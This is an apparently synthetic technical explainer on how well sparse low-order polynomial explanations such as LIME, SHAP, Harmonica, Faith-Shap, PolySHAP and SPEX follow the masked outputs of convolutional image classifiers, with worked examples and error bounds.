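# Can sparse low-order polynomials faithfully explain convolutional image classifiers?

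## Polynomial explanations of an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as beagle, fire engine, and teapot. For much of the past fifteen years, the usual kind has been the convolutional neural network, which may hold tens of millions of learned weights. Nobody can tell from those weights why a given photograph scored as it did. A common way to explain the score is to hide parts of the photograph, record how the score changes, and fit a short polynomial to the results. Its terms stand for regions of the picture and small groups of regions, so a user can see, for example, that the dog's head adds three points to the "beagle" score and the lawn adds almost nothing. How far to trust the polynomial depends on how closely its values follow the network's scores, and a short polynomial may not follow the scores of a strongly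 nonlinear network at all.

The nonlinearity comes from a few operations other than convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three, across the image and takes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at every position. The next layer does the same to the results, so later layers respond to larger areas of the image. Weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums, so a network made only of convolutions would reduce to a single weighted sum of pixel values. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero. Max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. At the end, softmax exponentiates the raw class scores, known as logits, and divides each result by their total to give probabilities.

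### From a photograph to a function of switches

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for classifiers of any kind, set the pattern for explaining a classifier by hiding parts of its input. For images, a segmentation algorithm first cuts the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The worked example in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) has 72 of them. LIME then draws a mask, a choice of which superpixels to keep and which to hide, in effect by tossing a fair coin for each one. *GLIME* (2023) lists the common replacements for a hidden superpixel as black, a blurred copy of the region, or its average colour. Finally, LIME runs the network on the altered picture and records the score of the class under study.

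The choice of fill-in is a modelling decision about what "absent" means. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard it as often the most consequential decision in attribution methods built on Shapley values. One can use a single fixed replacement, average over many replacements, or average over plausible images that agree with the visible part. The two averages agree only when the features are independent, and even then a single replacement can give a different number if the model is nonlinear.

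Once the photograph, segmentation, fill-in and class are fixed, only the mask varies. Let xᵢ = 1 if region i stays visible and xᵢ = 0 if it does not. With n regions, the network becomes a function f of n binary variables, the masked-output function, which has one value for each of the 2ⁿ masks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, point out that these values contain all the information about the network that removal-based methods can use, because such methods hold the input fixed and only keep or remove its features. Their image experiments explain ResNet-101, a convolutional network about a hundred layers deep, with 16 superpixels per image. That gives 65,536 masks, few enough to evaluate in full. With 72 superpixels there are about 5 × 10²¹, which is too many. According to *Explaining image classifiers by removing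 input features using generative models* (2019), the LIME authors' code defaults to 50 superpixels and samples 1,000 masks out of roughly 10¹⁵.

Every function of n switches is a polynomial, whatever network produced it. For any mask, the product of xᵢ for each region it keeps and (1 − xᵢ) for each region it hides equals 1 on that mask and 0 on all others. Multiplying each mask's product by the network's output on that mask and adding the results gives f exactly. Each switch is 0 or 1, so xᵢ² = xᵢ. The polynomial therefore needs no power above the first, and no term multiplies more than n regions together.

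A polynomial can therefore always match f exactly, but it may need up to 2ⁿ terms. The order of a polynomial is the largest number of features multiplied together in any term, and a polynomial is sparse if few of its terms are non-zero. A sparse polynomial can still have a high order, since a single product of ten regions is one term of order 10. Low order doesn't guarantee sparsity either. With 16 regions, a polynomial that has a constant and a weight on every region and every pair has order 2 but 137 terms, and adding all triples raises the count to 697. An explanation family is the set of functions allowed as explanations, such as all polynomials of order at most 2 with at most 50 terms. The question is whether any function in such a family closely approximates f.

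A polynomial of order 1 would exactly explain the convolution-only network, because hiding a region replaces its pixels with fixed ones and so changes any weighted sum of pixels by a fixed amount. Nonlinear steps introduce products. Suppose a unit receives 1 from each of two visible regions and has a built-in offset of −1. After the ReLU, its output is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals x₁x₂ when each switch is 0 or 1. Max pooling over the two regions gives max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. With n regions and an offset of −(n − 1), a single ReLU unit produces a term of order n. The architecture allows such terms to be large, but whether they are large in a trained network is an empirical question.

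### Two ways to write the same polynomial

Coding a switch as 1 or 0 leads to the Möbius form:

f(x) = Σ F(S) · ∏ xᵢ,

where the sum runs over all groups S of regions and the product over the members of the group. The product is 1 only when the whole group is visible, so it works as a logical AND. The weight F(S) is the Möbius coefficient, which game theorists know as the Harsanyi dividend. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, give the rule for computing it from the outputs:

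F(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T),

summed over all subgroups T of S, where f(T) is the output when exactly the regions in T are visible. For a pair this comes to the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. A non-zero result is an interaction, an effect of the group that the effects of its smaller parts do not add up to. Kang and colleagues show a vivid one in a language model that rates film reviews. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, and the pair has a strongly positive one.

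The Fourier form has the same shape but codes each switch as zᵢ = +1 for kept and −1 for hidden, so its terms are products of the zᵢ instead of the xᵢ. The Fourier coefficient of a group is the average, over all 2ⁿ masks, of the output times the group's product, which is +1 if an even number of the group's members are hidden and −1 if an odd number are. (Some papers code kept as −1, which flips the sign of every odd-order coefficient.) Unlike the Möbius products, the Fourier products are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all masks.

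This invented example has only three regions, so it can be worked out by hand. In a photograph of a dog, region 1 is the head, region 2 is the body, and region 3 is the lawn. The output is the logit for "dog".

| Group of regions | Output when only these are kept | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| head | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| body | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| lawn | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
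| head, body | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| head, lawn | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| body, lawn | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| all three | 9 | 4 | 0.5 |

The Möbius column follows from additions and subtractions. The head has 3 − 1 = 2, the head and body together have 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0, and all three have 9 − 5 − 3 − 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 4. For the Fourier column, the constant is the plain average of the eight outputs, 28/8 = 3.5. For the head, add the four outputs with the head visible (3 + 5 + 3 + 9 = 20), subtract the four without it (1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 8) and divide by eight, which gives 1.5. The rest go the same way, and the two polynomials are

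f = 1 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂x₃

f = 3.5 + 1.5z₁ + 1.5z₂ + 0.5z₃ + 0.5z₁z₂ + 0.5z₁z₃ + 0.5z₂z₃ + 0.5z₁z₂z₃.

Substituting xᵢ = (1 + zᵢ)/2 into the first polynomial yields the second, so they agree on every mask. The substitution cannot change the highest order, which is 3 in both, but it increases the number of terms from four to eight and changes what a coefficient means. The lawn has a Möbius coefficient of 0 because showing only the lawn adds nothing to the score. Its Fourier coefficient is 0.5, half the amount by which showing the lawn raises the score when averaged over whatever else is visible. The two polynomials can therefore give different but correct answers about whether the lawn matters to this classifier.

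The gap in the number of terms widens quickly as the groups get larger. A function that is 1 when all four of four regions are visible, and 0 otherwise, is the single Möbius term x₁x₂x₃x₄. Its Fourier form is the product of four factors (1 + zᵢ)/2, which expands to sixteen terms, each with weight 1/16. In general, an AND of d variables needs all 2ᵈ Fourier coefficients, as Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* when arguing for the Möbius form. Functions that need fewer terms in the Fourier form are also easy to find. Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases*, add a third coding, with 1 for hidden and 0 for kept, that needs fewer terms than either when any one region is enough on its own.

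| Function of four regions | Möbius terms (1 = kept) | Terms with 1 = hidden | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all four are visible, else 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 if at least one is visible, else 0 | 15 | 2 | 16 |
| +1 if an even number are hidden, else −1 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

The middle row is the worrying case for images because photographs contain a lot of redundant evidence. A classifier that needs only one of a dog's four visible paws behaves like an "at least one" function, as does max pooling. Such a function is dense in both standard forms but has very few terms in the third. A claim that a network's masked outputs are sparse therefore has to specify the form, while a claim about their order does not.

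### Measuring how close the polynomial is

Two common measures of faithfulness use the gap between the network's output f and the explanation g on each mask. The interpretation error of Zhang and colleagues averages this gap over a chosen distribution of masks. It is usually the root mean squared gap, so it has the same units as f, either logits or probability. Fidelity in the sense of R², the coefficient of determination, is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared gap to the variance of f over the same masks. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that g does no better than the best constant. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) notes that R² has no lower limit, and negative values do occur.

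For masks drawn uniformly, the Fourier form makes R² easy to compute. Because its products are orthogonal, the variance of f is the sum of the squared coefficients other than the constant (Parseval's identity), and dropping the higher-order terms leaves the best polynomial of a given order. In the dog example, the order-1 terms account for 4.75 of the total variance of 5.75, so the best order-1 polynomial has R² = 0.83, with an interpretation error of 1 logit. Adding the pairs raises R² to 0.96. Dropping higher-order terms from the Möbius form need not give the best polynomial. Without 4x₁x₂x₃, the Möbius form becomes an order-1 polynomial that is exact on seven of the eight masks, but its R² is only 0.65 because its error on the eighth is large.

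An explanation can do well on interpretation error and badly on R². If the score barely changes whatever one hides, a poor explanation has a tiny interpretation error but a very low R². Definitions of R² also vary. Kang and colleagues divide by the mean square of f rather than its variance, which is equivalent only if the outputs average zero, as they say they generally arrange. Without that adjustment, the constant 3.5 would score 0.68 on their formula, even though it explains nothing about the dog.

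The set of masks matters more than either of these. Four masks in the example hide at most one region. The network outputs 9 with nothing hidden, 3 without the head, 3 without the body and 5 without the lawn. An order-1 polynomial that starts at 9 and subtracts 6 for a missing head, 6 for a missing body and 4 for a missing lawn fits all four outputs exactly, so R² = 1 on those masks. On all eight masks, the same polynomial has R² = −1.4, and it predicts −7 for the fully hidden image, where the network outputs 1. An R² is close to meaningless without the distribution of masks used to compute it, and a high R² is much easier to get with light masking than with heavy masking.

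### LIME and SHAP as polynomials of order 1

The two best-known explanation methods both use the smallest family worth having. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and several other methods share one form, a constant plus one weight per feature:

g(x) = φ₀ + φ₁x₁ + … + φₙxₙ.

Additive feature attribution methods explain a model with a polynomial of order 1, which has no interaction terms. The methods differ in which polynomial they choose.

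LIME fits the coefficients by regression on sampled masks, giving more weight to masks near the original image. It also caps the number of non-zero coefficients, at ten superpixels in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's image example. The weighting is used in the hope that any model behaves simply near a given input, but it does not always work. When Gaudel and colleagues narrowed LIME's neighbourhood on a table of wine measurements, nearly all the weight fell on the original input and the fitted coefficients shrank to zero.

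SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper, sets the weights to Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The rule splits each Möbius coefficient F(S), including those for interactions, equally among the members of S. In the dog example, the head and the body get 2 + 4/3 ≈ 3.33 each and the lawn gets 1.33. With the constant 1, they sum to 9, the network's output on the full photograph. Lundberg and Lee require this match at the original input and call it local accuracy; other authors call it efficiency or completeness.

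The Shapley polynomial matches the network exactly on the unmasked photograph, but over all eight masks its R² is 0.42, about half of what order 1 can achieve. The best order-1 polynomial, 3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, follows the network better on average, but its largest error is on the unmasked photograph, the one the user asked about, where it gives 7 and the network gives 9. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with a doctor whose AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and credits three test results with 1, 1 and 2 units. The doctor asks what would happen without the third result and expects 2, but the system recommends 3. The credits add up to the original recommendation but don't correctly predict the new one. The effect can be severe in real models. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, mention earlier tests, mostly on language models, in which SHAP's R² fell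 below zero.

"Faithful" can thus mean exact at the original image or close on average over masks, and authors do not always say which. It can also mean that the explanation describes how the network arrives at its output, but no polynomial of this type can be called faithful in that sense. The term 4x₁x₂x₃ in the example might come from a single ReLU unit near the end of the network or from many layers working together. Two networks that differed in this way would give the same eight outputs and so the same polynomial, with R² = 1 for both. Butler and colleagues separate the question of which combinations of inputs matter from how the model computes with them, and regard answering the first as groundwork for the second. Unless qualified, "fidelity" means only closeness to the model's outputs over a stated set of masks.

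Even that has a limitation, which Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out at the start. No pattern of visible and hidden superpixels will explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the model responds to a property of the whole picture. They also conceded that there may be no faithful sparse linear explanation if a model is highly nonlinear even near the input. They suggested estimating the faithfulness of each explanation, showing the estimate to the user, and perhaps using it to choose between families of explanations. They left that choice to future work because linear explanations had worked quite well in their experiments.

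## Fitting a sparse polynomial to masked images

Adding interactions to the order-1 polynomials of LIME and SHAP is simple in principle, but the number of possible terms grows roughly as nᵈ for n regions and order d. The table gives the total number of terms, including the constant, for the 16 superpixels that Zhang and colleagues used and for the 196 patches made by cutting a 224×224-pixel image into 16×16-pixel squares.

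| Highest order | 16 regions | 196 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 197 |
| 2 | 137 | 19,307 |
| 3 | 697 | 1,255,087 |
| 5 | 6,885 | 2,350,534,656 |

With 16 superpixels, one can evaluate every mask, so sampling only saves time. This is impossible with 196 patches, and a few thousand runs give fewer measurements than there are unknown coefficients, even at order 2. Fitting the polynomial then requires an assumption about the masked-output function f, and the methods differ mainly in which assumption they use.

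### Averaging one coefficient at a time

A Fourier coefficient is an average over all masks, so we can estimate it by averaging over a random sample of them. The low-degree estimator, which Linial, Mansour and Nisan published in 1993, draws T masks by tossing a fair coin for each region and runs the network on each mask. For every group of regions up to the chosen order, it multiplies each output by the product of the mask's +1s and −1s for those regions, then averages the results to get the group's coefficient in the explanation.

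Zhang and colleagues give the guarantee. If the output never exceeds B in size, then

T ≥ (2B²/ε²) · ln(2|C|/δ)

masks put all |C| coefficients within ε of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a probability output (B = 1), an ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 8,200 masks for 697 terms and 14,200 for 1,255,087 terms. That looks cheap, but an error of 0.05 in each of 697 coefficients is not small, because the squared errors add up. On average, their total is close to |C|/T times the mean square of f. If the outputs average zero, 2,000 masks and 697 terms cost about a third of the variance in estimation error alone. With 19,307 terms, the error is nearly ten times the variance, far worse than the best constant.

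The estimator uses masks inefficiently because it estimates each coefficient separately instead of requiring the coefficients to jointly reproduce the outputs. In the dog example, the lawn's coefficient is 0.5, and its estimate from 100 random masks has a standard error of about 0.42, although the eight distinct outputs determine the coefficient exactly. The method requires f to be low-order but does not require it to be sparse. If f has large high-order terms, the explanation omits them, and they add noise to every average. When Zhang and colleagues explained a convolutional network that classifies sentences, the low-degree estimator used five times as many masks as Harmonica and still had a larger error.

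### Harmonica: one regression over all the terms

Harmonica estimates all the coefficients together. Hazan, Klivans and Yuan (2017), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, designed it for choosing the training settings of neural networks. There, each switch is a setting and each evaluation means training a network, so evaluations are scarce. Zhang and colleagues turned it into an explanation method by letting the switches hide words or superpixels. It has three steps:

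1. Draw T masks uniformly and run the network on each.
2. List every group S up to the chosen order and work out its product χ_S on each mask. This gives a table with T rows and |C| columns.
3. Find the coefficients α that minimise Σₜ (Σ_S α_S χ_S(xₜ) − f(xₜ))² + λ Σ_S |α_S|.

The first part of the expression is ordinary least squares. The second, the lasso penalty, penalizes the absolute size of every coefficient, which drives many of them to exactly zero. The original algorithm then keeps only the s largest coefficients, while Zhang and colleagues keep all the coefficients the regression returns. The list of terms need not stop at one order. For example, a user can add a single product of four regions to a list of pairs.

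When the sample contains every mask exactly once, the lasso moves each true Fourier coefficient towards zero by λ/(2T), stopping at zero. In the dog example, with T = 8 masks and λ = 8, the shift is 0.5, so 3.5 becomes 3, the two coefficients of 1.5 become 1, and the five coefficients of 0.5 become 0. The fitted polynomial is 3 + z₁ + z₂, with an R² of 0.65. Refitting these three terms without the penalty raises R² to 0.78. Both fits omit the lawn and all the interactions, even though the lawn raises the score by 4 when the head and body are visible.

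The theory requires two things of f. The listed terms must carry nearly all of its mean square, with at most ε/4 outside them, and the absolute values of its Fourier coefficients must sum to at most s. The number of masks needed is then of the order of

(s²/ε) · log|C|,

leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, where ε is the mean squared gap between explanation and network. The condition on the sum is weaker than sparsity. An AND of ten regions has 1,024 non-zero Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024, and they sum to 1. Hazan and colleagues cite a result that makes such functions manageable: keeping only the coefficients of size at least ε/s leaves at most s²/ε terms and a mean squared error of at most ε.

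When ε is the mean squared error of the whole polynomial, both this bound and the low-degree estimator's bound grow as 1/ε. The gain is that s² replaces the number of terms |C|, which makes the bound much smaller if f has a small coefficient sum but doesn't help otherwise. Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as a dependence on 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but in the 1/ε² formula ε bounds the error of a single coefficient.

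Harmonica therefore needs few extra masks at higher order, but much more computation. Going from 697 terms to 1,255,087 roughly doubles log|C|, but the regression table for 2,000 masks grows from 1.4 million entries to 2.5 billion, about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. The method is quick at the smaller scale. On short film-review sentences with 2,000 masks, Zhang and colleagues report 225 seconds at order 2 and 616 at order 3, compared with 1,499 for LIME, though they ran LIME's masks one after another and Harmonica's in parallel. In their ImageNet tests, order-3 Harmonica approximated a ResNet-101 more closely than LIME, SHAP or the order-2 Shapley indices.

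The AND of ten regions also shows how the method fails. Its coefficient sum is very small, but the terms up to order 2 hold only 5% of its variance, and those up to order 3 hold 17%. Uniform masks add to the difficulty because all ten regions are visible in only one mask out of 1,024 on average, or about two in a sample of 2,000. The guarantee does not rule out this failure, because an explanation that always returns 0 already has a mean squared error below 0.001.

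Scarce data justifies the sparsity assumption better than interpretability does. In a blog post on the original algorithm, Irpan notes that without the penalty a regression can spread a little weight over thousands of terms, which is one of the easiest ways to overfit. Zhang and colleagues instead defend the assumption by arguing that a function with its weight spread over many high-order terms is hard to interpret anyway, so no method could explain it well. That is true of some functions, but "the score rises only if all ten regions are visible" is a short, clear explanation of a function that has no short Fourier polynomial.

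### Shapley values for groups

Another line of work extends Shapley values, with their exact match on the unmasked photograph, to groups of regions.

Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal defined one such extension in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). For a chosen top order k, each group of fewer than k regions gets its Möbius coefficient. The coefficient of a group of exactly k regions is its average interaction over random orderings of all n regions. For each ordering, the interaction is measured against a background in which the only visible regions are those that come before every member of the group. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives this average in closed form, in which each background of t visible regions has weight k/n divided by the number of ways to choose t regions from n − 1.

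These weights are a concern for images. With 16 superpixels and k = 2, each pair has 16,384 possible backgrounds, and the one with every other superpixel hidden gets an eighth of the total weight. The single-region coefficients depend entirely on pictures with at most one superpixel visible, and training sets of whole photographs contain few images like these. The index reproduces f exactly if f has order k or less. Otherwise, all the higher-order effects go into the terms of order k. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) criticise this in *Faith-Shap* as inordinately favouring the top order.

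Their alternative comes from regression. Shapley values are the coefficients of the order-1 polynomial that best fits f under a particular weighting of the masks, subject to an exact match on the fully visible and fully hidden images. Faith-Shap keeps the weighting and the two constraints and allows products up to order ℓ. Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only index that both solves a weighted regression of this kind and satisfies the natural extensions of Shapley's four axioms. (The axioms alone determine a unique answer at order 1 but not above it.)

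The weight of a mask that keeps k of n regions is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k − 1 items from n − 2. With 16 superpixels, the 32 masks that keep or hide exactly one superpixel carry 32% of the weight but make up only 0.05% of masks under uniform sampling. Faith-Shap therefore fits best on masks that keep almost none or almost all of the superpixels, and measuring its R² on uniform masks tests it on a distribution it was not optimised for. Weighting all masks equally and dropping the constraints gives a variant called Faith-Banzhaf, which is the Fourier polynomial cut off at order ℓ.

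The dog example, whose only Möbius interaction has a value of 4 and involves all three regions, shows the differences at order 2. The coefficients are for switches coded 1 and 0, and within each row every pair has the same coefficient.

| Method | Constant | Head, body (each) | Lawn | Each pair | Full photograph (network: 9) | R², all eight masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 9 | 0.88 |
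| Faith-Shap | 1 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2 | 9 | 0.94 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 8.5 | 0.96 |

Shapley-Taylor splits the missing 4 equally among the three pairs and leaves the single-region coefficients unchanged. The two regressions also change the lower-order terms to compensate, and both give the lawn a negative coefficient, although showing the lawn never lowers the score. When the polynomial's order is too low, a coefficient reflects the best approximation that order allows and may not match any effect in the network.

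Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on invented polynomials of three variables. For an order-3 polynomial, they report that Faith-Shap, Harmonica and the low-degree estimator recovered all eight values, while order-3 Shapley-Taylor recovered only two. With three features and k = 3, the Shapley-Taylor index reduces by definition to the Möbius coefficients, which reproduce any function exactly, so the error must come from how they computed the index or turned it into a polynomial.

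### PolySHAP

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, also fit a polynomial with interactions, but as a means of getting better Shapley values. They start from KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampling version of SHAP, which draws masks, fits an order-1 polynomial with the Shapley weights and reports its coefficients. PolySHAP changes the middle step:

1. Choose which interactions to include, such as all pairs, or all pairs and half of the triples.
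2. Draw more masks than there are coefficients, and run the network on each.
3. Solve the weighted least-squares problem with the exact match at both extremes. There is no lasso penalty.
4. Share each interaction's coefficient equally among its members and add the shares to their single-region coefficients.

The last step gives the estimated Shapley values. They are exact if every mask is included, regardless of which interactions are on the list. If the list also contains every interaction up to order k, the polynomial from step 3 is order-k Faith-Shap. In the Faith-Shap row above, the head gets 1.33 + 2/2 + 2/2 = 3.33, which is its Shapley value.

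Because PolySHAP does not assume sparsity, it needs many more masks than the lasso does. With 196 patches, the regression has a unique solution only if there are over 19,000 masks at order 2, or over 1.25 million at order 3. Not assuming sparsity also lets Fumagalli and colleagues cite an error guarantee that holds for any f. For p coefficients and suitably chosen sampling probabilities, a number of masks that grows as p log p + p/ε is enough to bring the weighted squared error within a factor of 1 + ε of that of the best polynomial with the same terms, though even that polynomial may fit f poorly.

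Many implementations of KernelSHAP draw masks in pairs, each mask with its complement, which hides every region the first mask keeps and keeps every region it hides. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the same Shapley values as paired order-2 PolySHAP, provided there are enough masks to fit the order-2 version. The Fourier form suggests why. Switching to the complement flips the sign of every zᵢ, so the product of any two zᵢ keeps its value and cancels in the difference between the two outputs. Shapley values depend only on such differences. The same cancellation applies to every product of an even number of regions, which is consistent with their observation, not yet proved in the paper, that order 4 with pairing gives the same Shapley values as order 3.

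Despite the theorem, KernelSHAP's order-1 polynomial can be less faithful than a polynomial of order 2. In the dog example with all masks, both methods return the same Shapley values, but the order-1 polynomial has an R² of 0.42 and the order-2 polynomial 0.94.

The experiments by Fumagalli and colleagues also do not measure how closely a polynomial follows an image classifier on masked images. Their image tests used ResNet18, a small convolutional network, with 14 superpixels, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with 9 or 16 patches. With so few regions, they could evaluate every mask and compute the true Shapley values. For 30 inputs per task, they measured the mean squared error of the estimated Shapley values, how many of the top five regions matched, and the rank correlation. Without pairing, higher orders gave more accurate values once there were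 enough masks, and including even half of the pairwise terms helped. With pairing, the improvement began at order 3, and the five datasets they name as the clearest successes are all tables of numbers. The accuracy gained at order 3 is therefore not evidence that a polynomial follows ResNet18 closely.

### Finding high-order terms without listing them

All of these methods start with a list of candidate terms, which is too long to use at order 5 on 196 patches. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid the list by designing the masks so that the large terms can be identified from the outputs. They developed the method for language models, with inputs of up to about a thousand words or sentences.

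SPEX starts by using a random binary matrix to turn the 256 combinations of eight on-off choices into 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the network's 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, each the sum of many of f's coefficients. If f is sparse, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. To find which group of regions that coefficient belongs to, SPEX flips a chosen set of regions in all 256 masks and runs the network again. The coefficient changes sign exactly when its group shares an odd number of regions with the flipped set, so each repetition gives one bit of information about the group. SPEX takes the flipped sets from an error-correcting code, so about t·log₂n repetitions are enough to identify a group of up to t regions, even when some of the bits are wrong. It then subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other sums containing it, which may leave another sum with just one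 large coefficient, and continues until it finds no more.

With the paper's settings of three random matrices and t = 5, SPEX uses 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂n masks. For 196 patches, that is about 29,000 masks, compared with 2.35 billion possible terms up to order 5. For 16 superpixels, it is 15,360, nearly a quarter of all possible masks, so there is little reason to use SPEX at that scale.

The search uses the Fourier form because each Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, in which errors partly cancel. A Möbius coefficient for ten regions adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs without dividing, so independent errors of a given size produce an error 32 times as large in the coefficient. Kang and colleagues say an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius coefficients failed in practice for this reason.

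SPEX relies on f having a sparse Fourier form whose large terms are of low order. If thousands of coefficients have similar sizes, nearly every one of the 256 sums mixes several of them, so SPEX can't cleanly decode the coefficients. SPEX also needs enough masks. In tests by Butler and colleagues with 2 to 8 times n·log₂n masks, it was competitive with an order-1 lasso only at the larger mask counts.

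ProxySPEX, their answer to this problem, adds the assumption that f is hierarchical, meaning that a large high-order coefficient usually comes with large coefficients for its subgroups. The procedure is simple:

1. Draw masks uniformly and run the network on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are a sum of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the ones before it.
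3. Convert the trees into a Fourier polynomial and keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in their sentiment and image-captioning tests.
4. Optionally, refit those coefficients to the original outputs by regression.

The conversion is exact because each leaf of a tree is an AND of the switches on the path to it. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, and each leaf expands into at most 2ᵈ Fourier terms, so a tree contributes at most 4ᵈ terms, all of order d or lower. On a sentiment classifier and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth as many network runs.

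Trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow greedily, splitting at each step on the region that most reduces the remaining error. If f is just the product z₁z₂, splitting on either region alone leaves the average at zero on both sides. Neither split reduces the error, so the algorithm may never find the pair. The two simple units from the convolutional network are less prone to this problem because they are perfectly hierarchical. A ReLU that fires only when all its regions are visible and a max-pooling unit that fires when any one of them is visible both have Fourier coefficients of equal size for every non-empty subgroup of regions. But with ten regions, each unit has over a thousand of these coefficients, so keeping the top 200 would discard most of the variance.

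The evidence for hierarchy is also narrow. Butler and colleagues took 20 inputs from each of two tasks and, for each group with a large coefficient, measured the share of its subgroups with one fewer member that also had large coefficients. This share averaged above 80%. But they took the coefficients from SPEX polynomials with an R² above 0.9, so the result covers only functions that a sparse polynomial fits well. Both models were transformers, so it is weak evidence about convolutional networks.

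## The error left when the model lies outside the family

Harmonica, SPEX and the low-degree estimator all work best when some polynomial in their explanation family is close to the masked-output function f. A strongly nonlinear network may have no such polynomial. If the masks are uniform, a short calculation gives the resulting error exactly.

### The squared error, term by term

Let C be the list of groups the family allows, for example all groups of at most d regions. An explanation is then g = Σ c_S χ_S, summed over the groups in C, where χ_S is the product of the +1 and −1 switches in S. The network's function f has a Fourier coefficient f̂(S) for every group, on the list or not. Subtracting g from f gives

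f − g = Σ_{S in C} (f̂(S) − c_S) χ_S + Σ_{S not in C} f̂(S) χ_S.

Squaring this expression produces a product χ_S χ_T for every pair of groups. If S and T are different groups, the product averages to zero over all masks, because the Fourier products are orthogonal. If they are the same group, it equals 1 on every mask. Only the squares survive the averaging:

mean squared error = Σ_{S in C} (f̂(S) − c_S)² + Σ_{S not in C} f̂(S)².

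This is Parseval's identity applied to f − g. The choice of coefficients affects only the sum over C, which is zero when every c_S equals f̂(S). The best polynomial of order d is therefore the Fourier form cut off after order d, and its mean squared error is the sum of the squared omitted coefficients. In the dog example, the order-1 error of 1 logit comes from four omitted coefficients of 0.5.

The sum over the omitted groups is the approximation error. It depends on the network, the photograph, the masking and the family, but not on the number of masks evaluated. Fitting from a finite sample adds estimation error, which is the sum over C. For ordinary least squares with p terms and T masks, where T is much larger than p, the estimation error is roughly p/T times the approximation error. With 16 superpixels and order 2, p is 137, so the total error is about 7% above the approximation error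 with 2,000 masks and about 0.7% above it with 20,000. If the best order-2 polynomial has an R² of 0.60, 2,000 masks will give about 0.57, and adding masks cannot raise it above 0.60. The low-degree estimator's guarantee covers only estimation error, while Harmonica's covers the total error only by assuming that the approximation error is small.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) makes the same separation in predicting how a language model's output changes when an experimenter alters several internal components at once. The part of the response that the allowed terms cannot reproduce sets a lower bound on the error of every fit, and more measurements only improve the estimate of a polynomial from the wrong family. The bound can be small. For one set of responses from Qwen-2.5-7B, a calibrated additive fit reached an R² of 0.983 on held-out interventions, and adding pair terms brought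 no detectable gain. In GPT-2-small, an older and much smaller model, a pair term improved the predictions.

Holding out some masks matters because a small sample can hide approximation error. Suppose f is a pure four-way product and someone fits all 137 terms of an order-2 polynomial to 200 masks. R² on those masks will be about 0.7, because 137 free coefficients can fit most of the variation in 200 values. On new masks, R² will be well below zero.

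### All four regions, or any one of them

The earlier example function, which is 1 when all four regions are visible and 0 otherwise, has sixteen Fourier coefficients, all equal to 1/16. Apart from the constant, these belong to four single regions, six pairs, four triples and one group of four, and each accounts for 1/15 of the variance. R² is therefore 4/15 at order 1, 10/15 at order 2 and 14/15 at order 3.

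A function that is 1 when at least one of the four regions is visible gives the same fractions. It equals 1 minus "all four are hidden", which changes the constant and some of the signs but not the size of any other coefficient. The fractions also stay the same if the photograph has a dozen more regions that don't affect the score.

| Function of four regions | R² at order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
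|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all four are visible, else 0 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 1 if at least one is visible, else 0 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 |
| +1 if an even number are hidden, else −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With switches coded 1 and 0, the best order-1 polynomials are

all four needed: g = −3/16 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/8

any one enough: g = 11/16 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/8.

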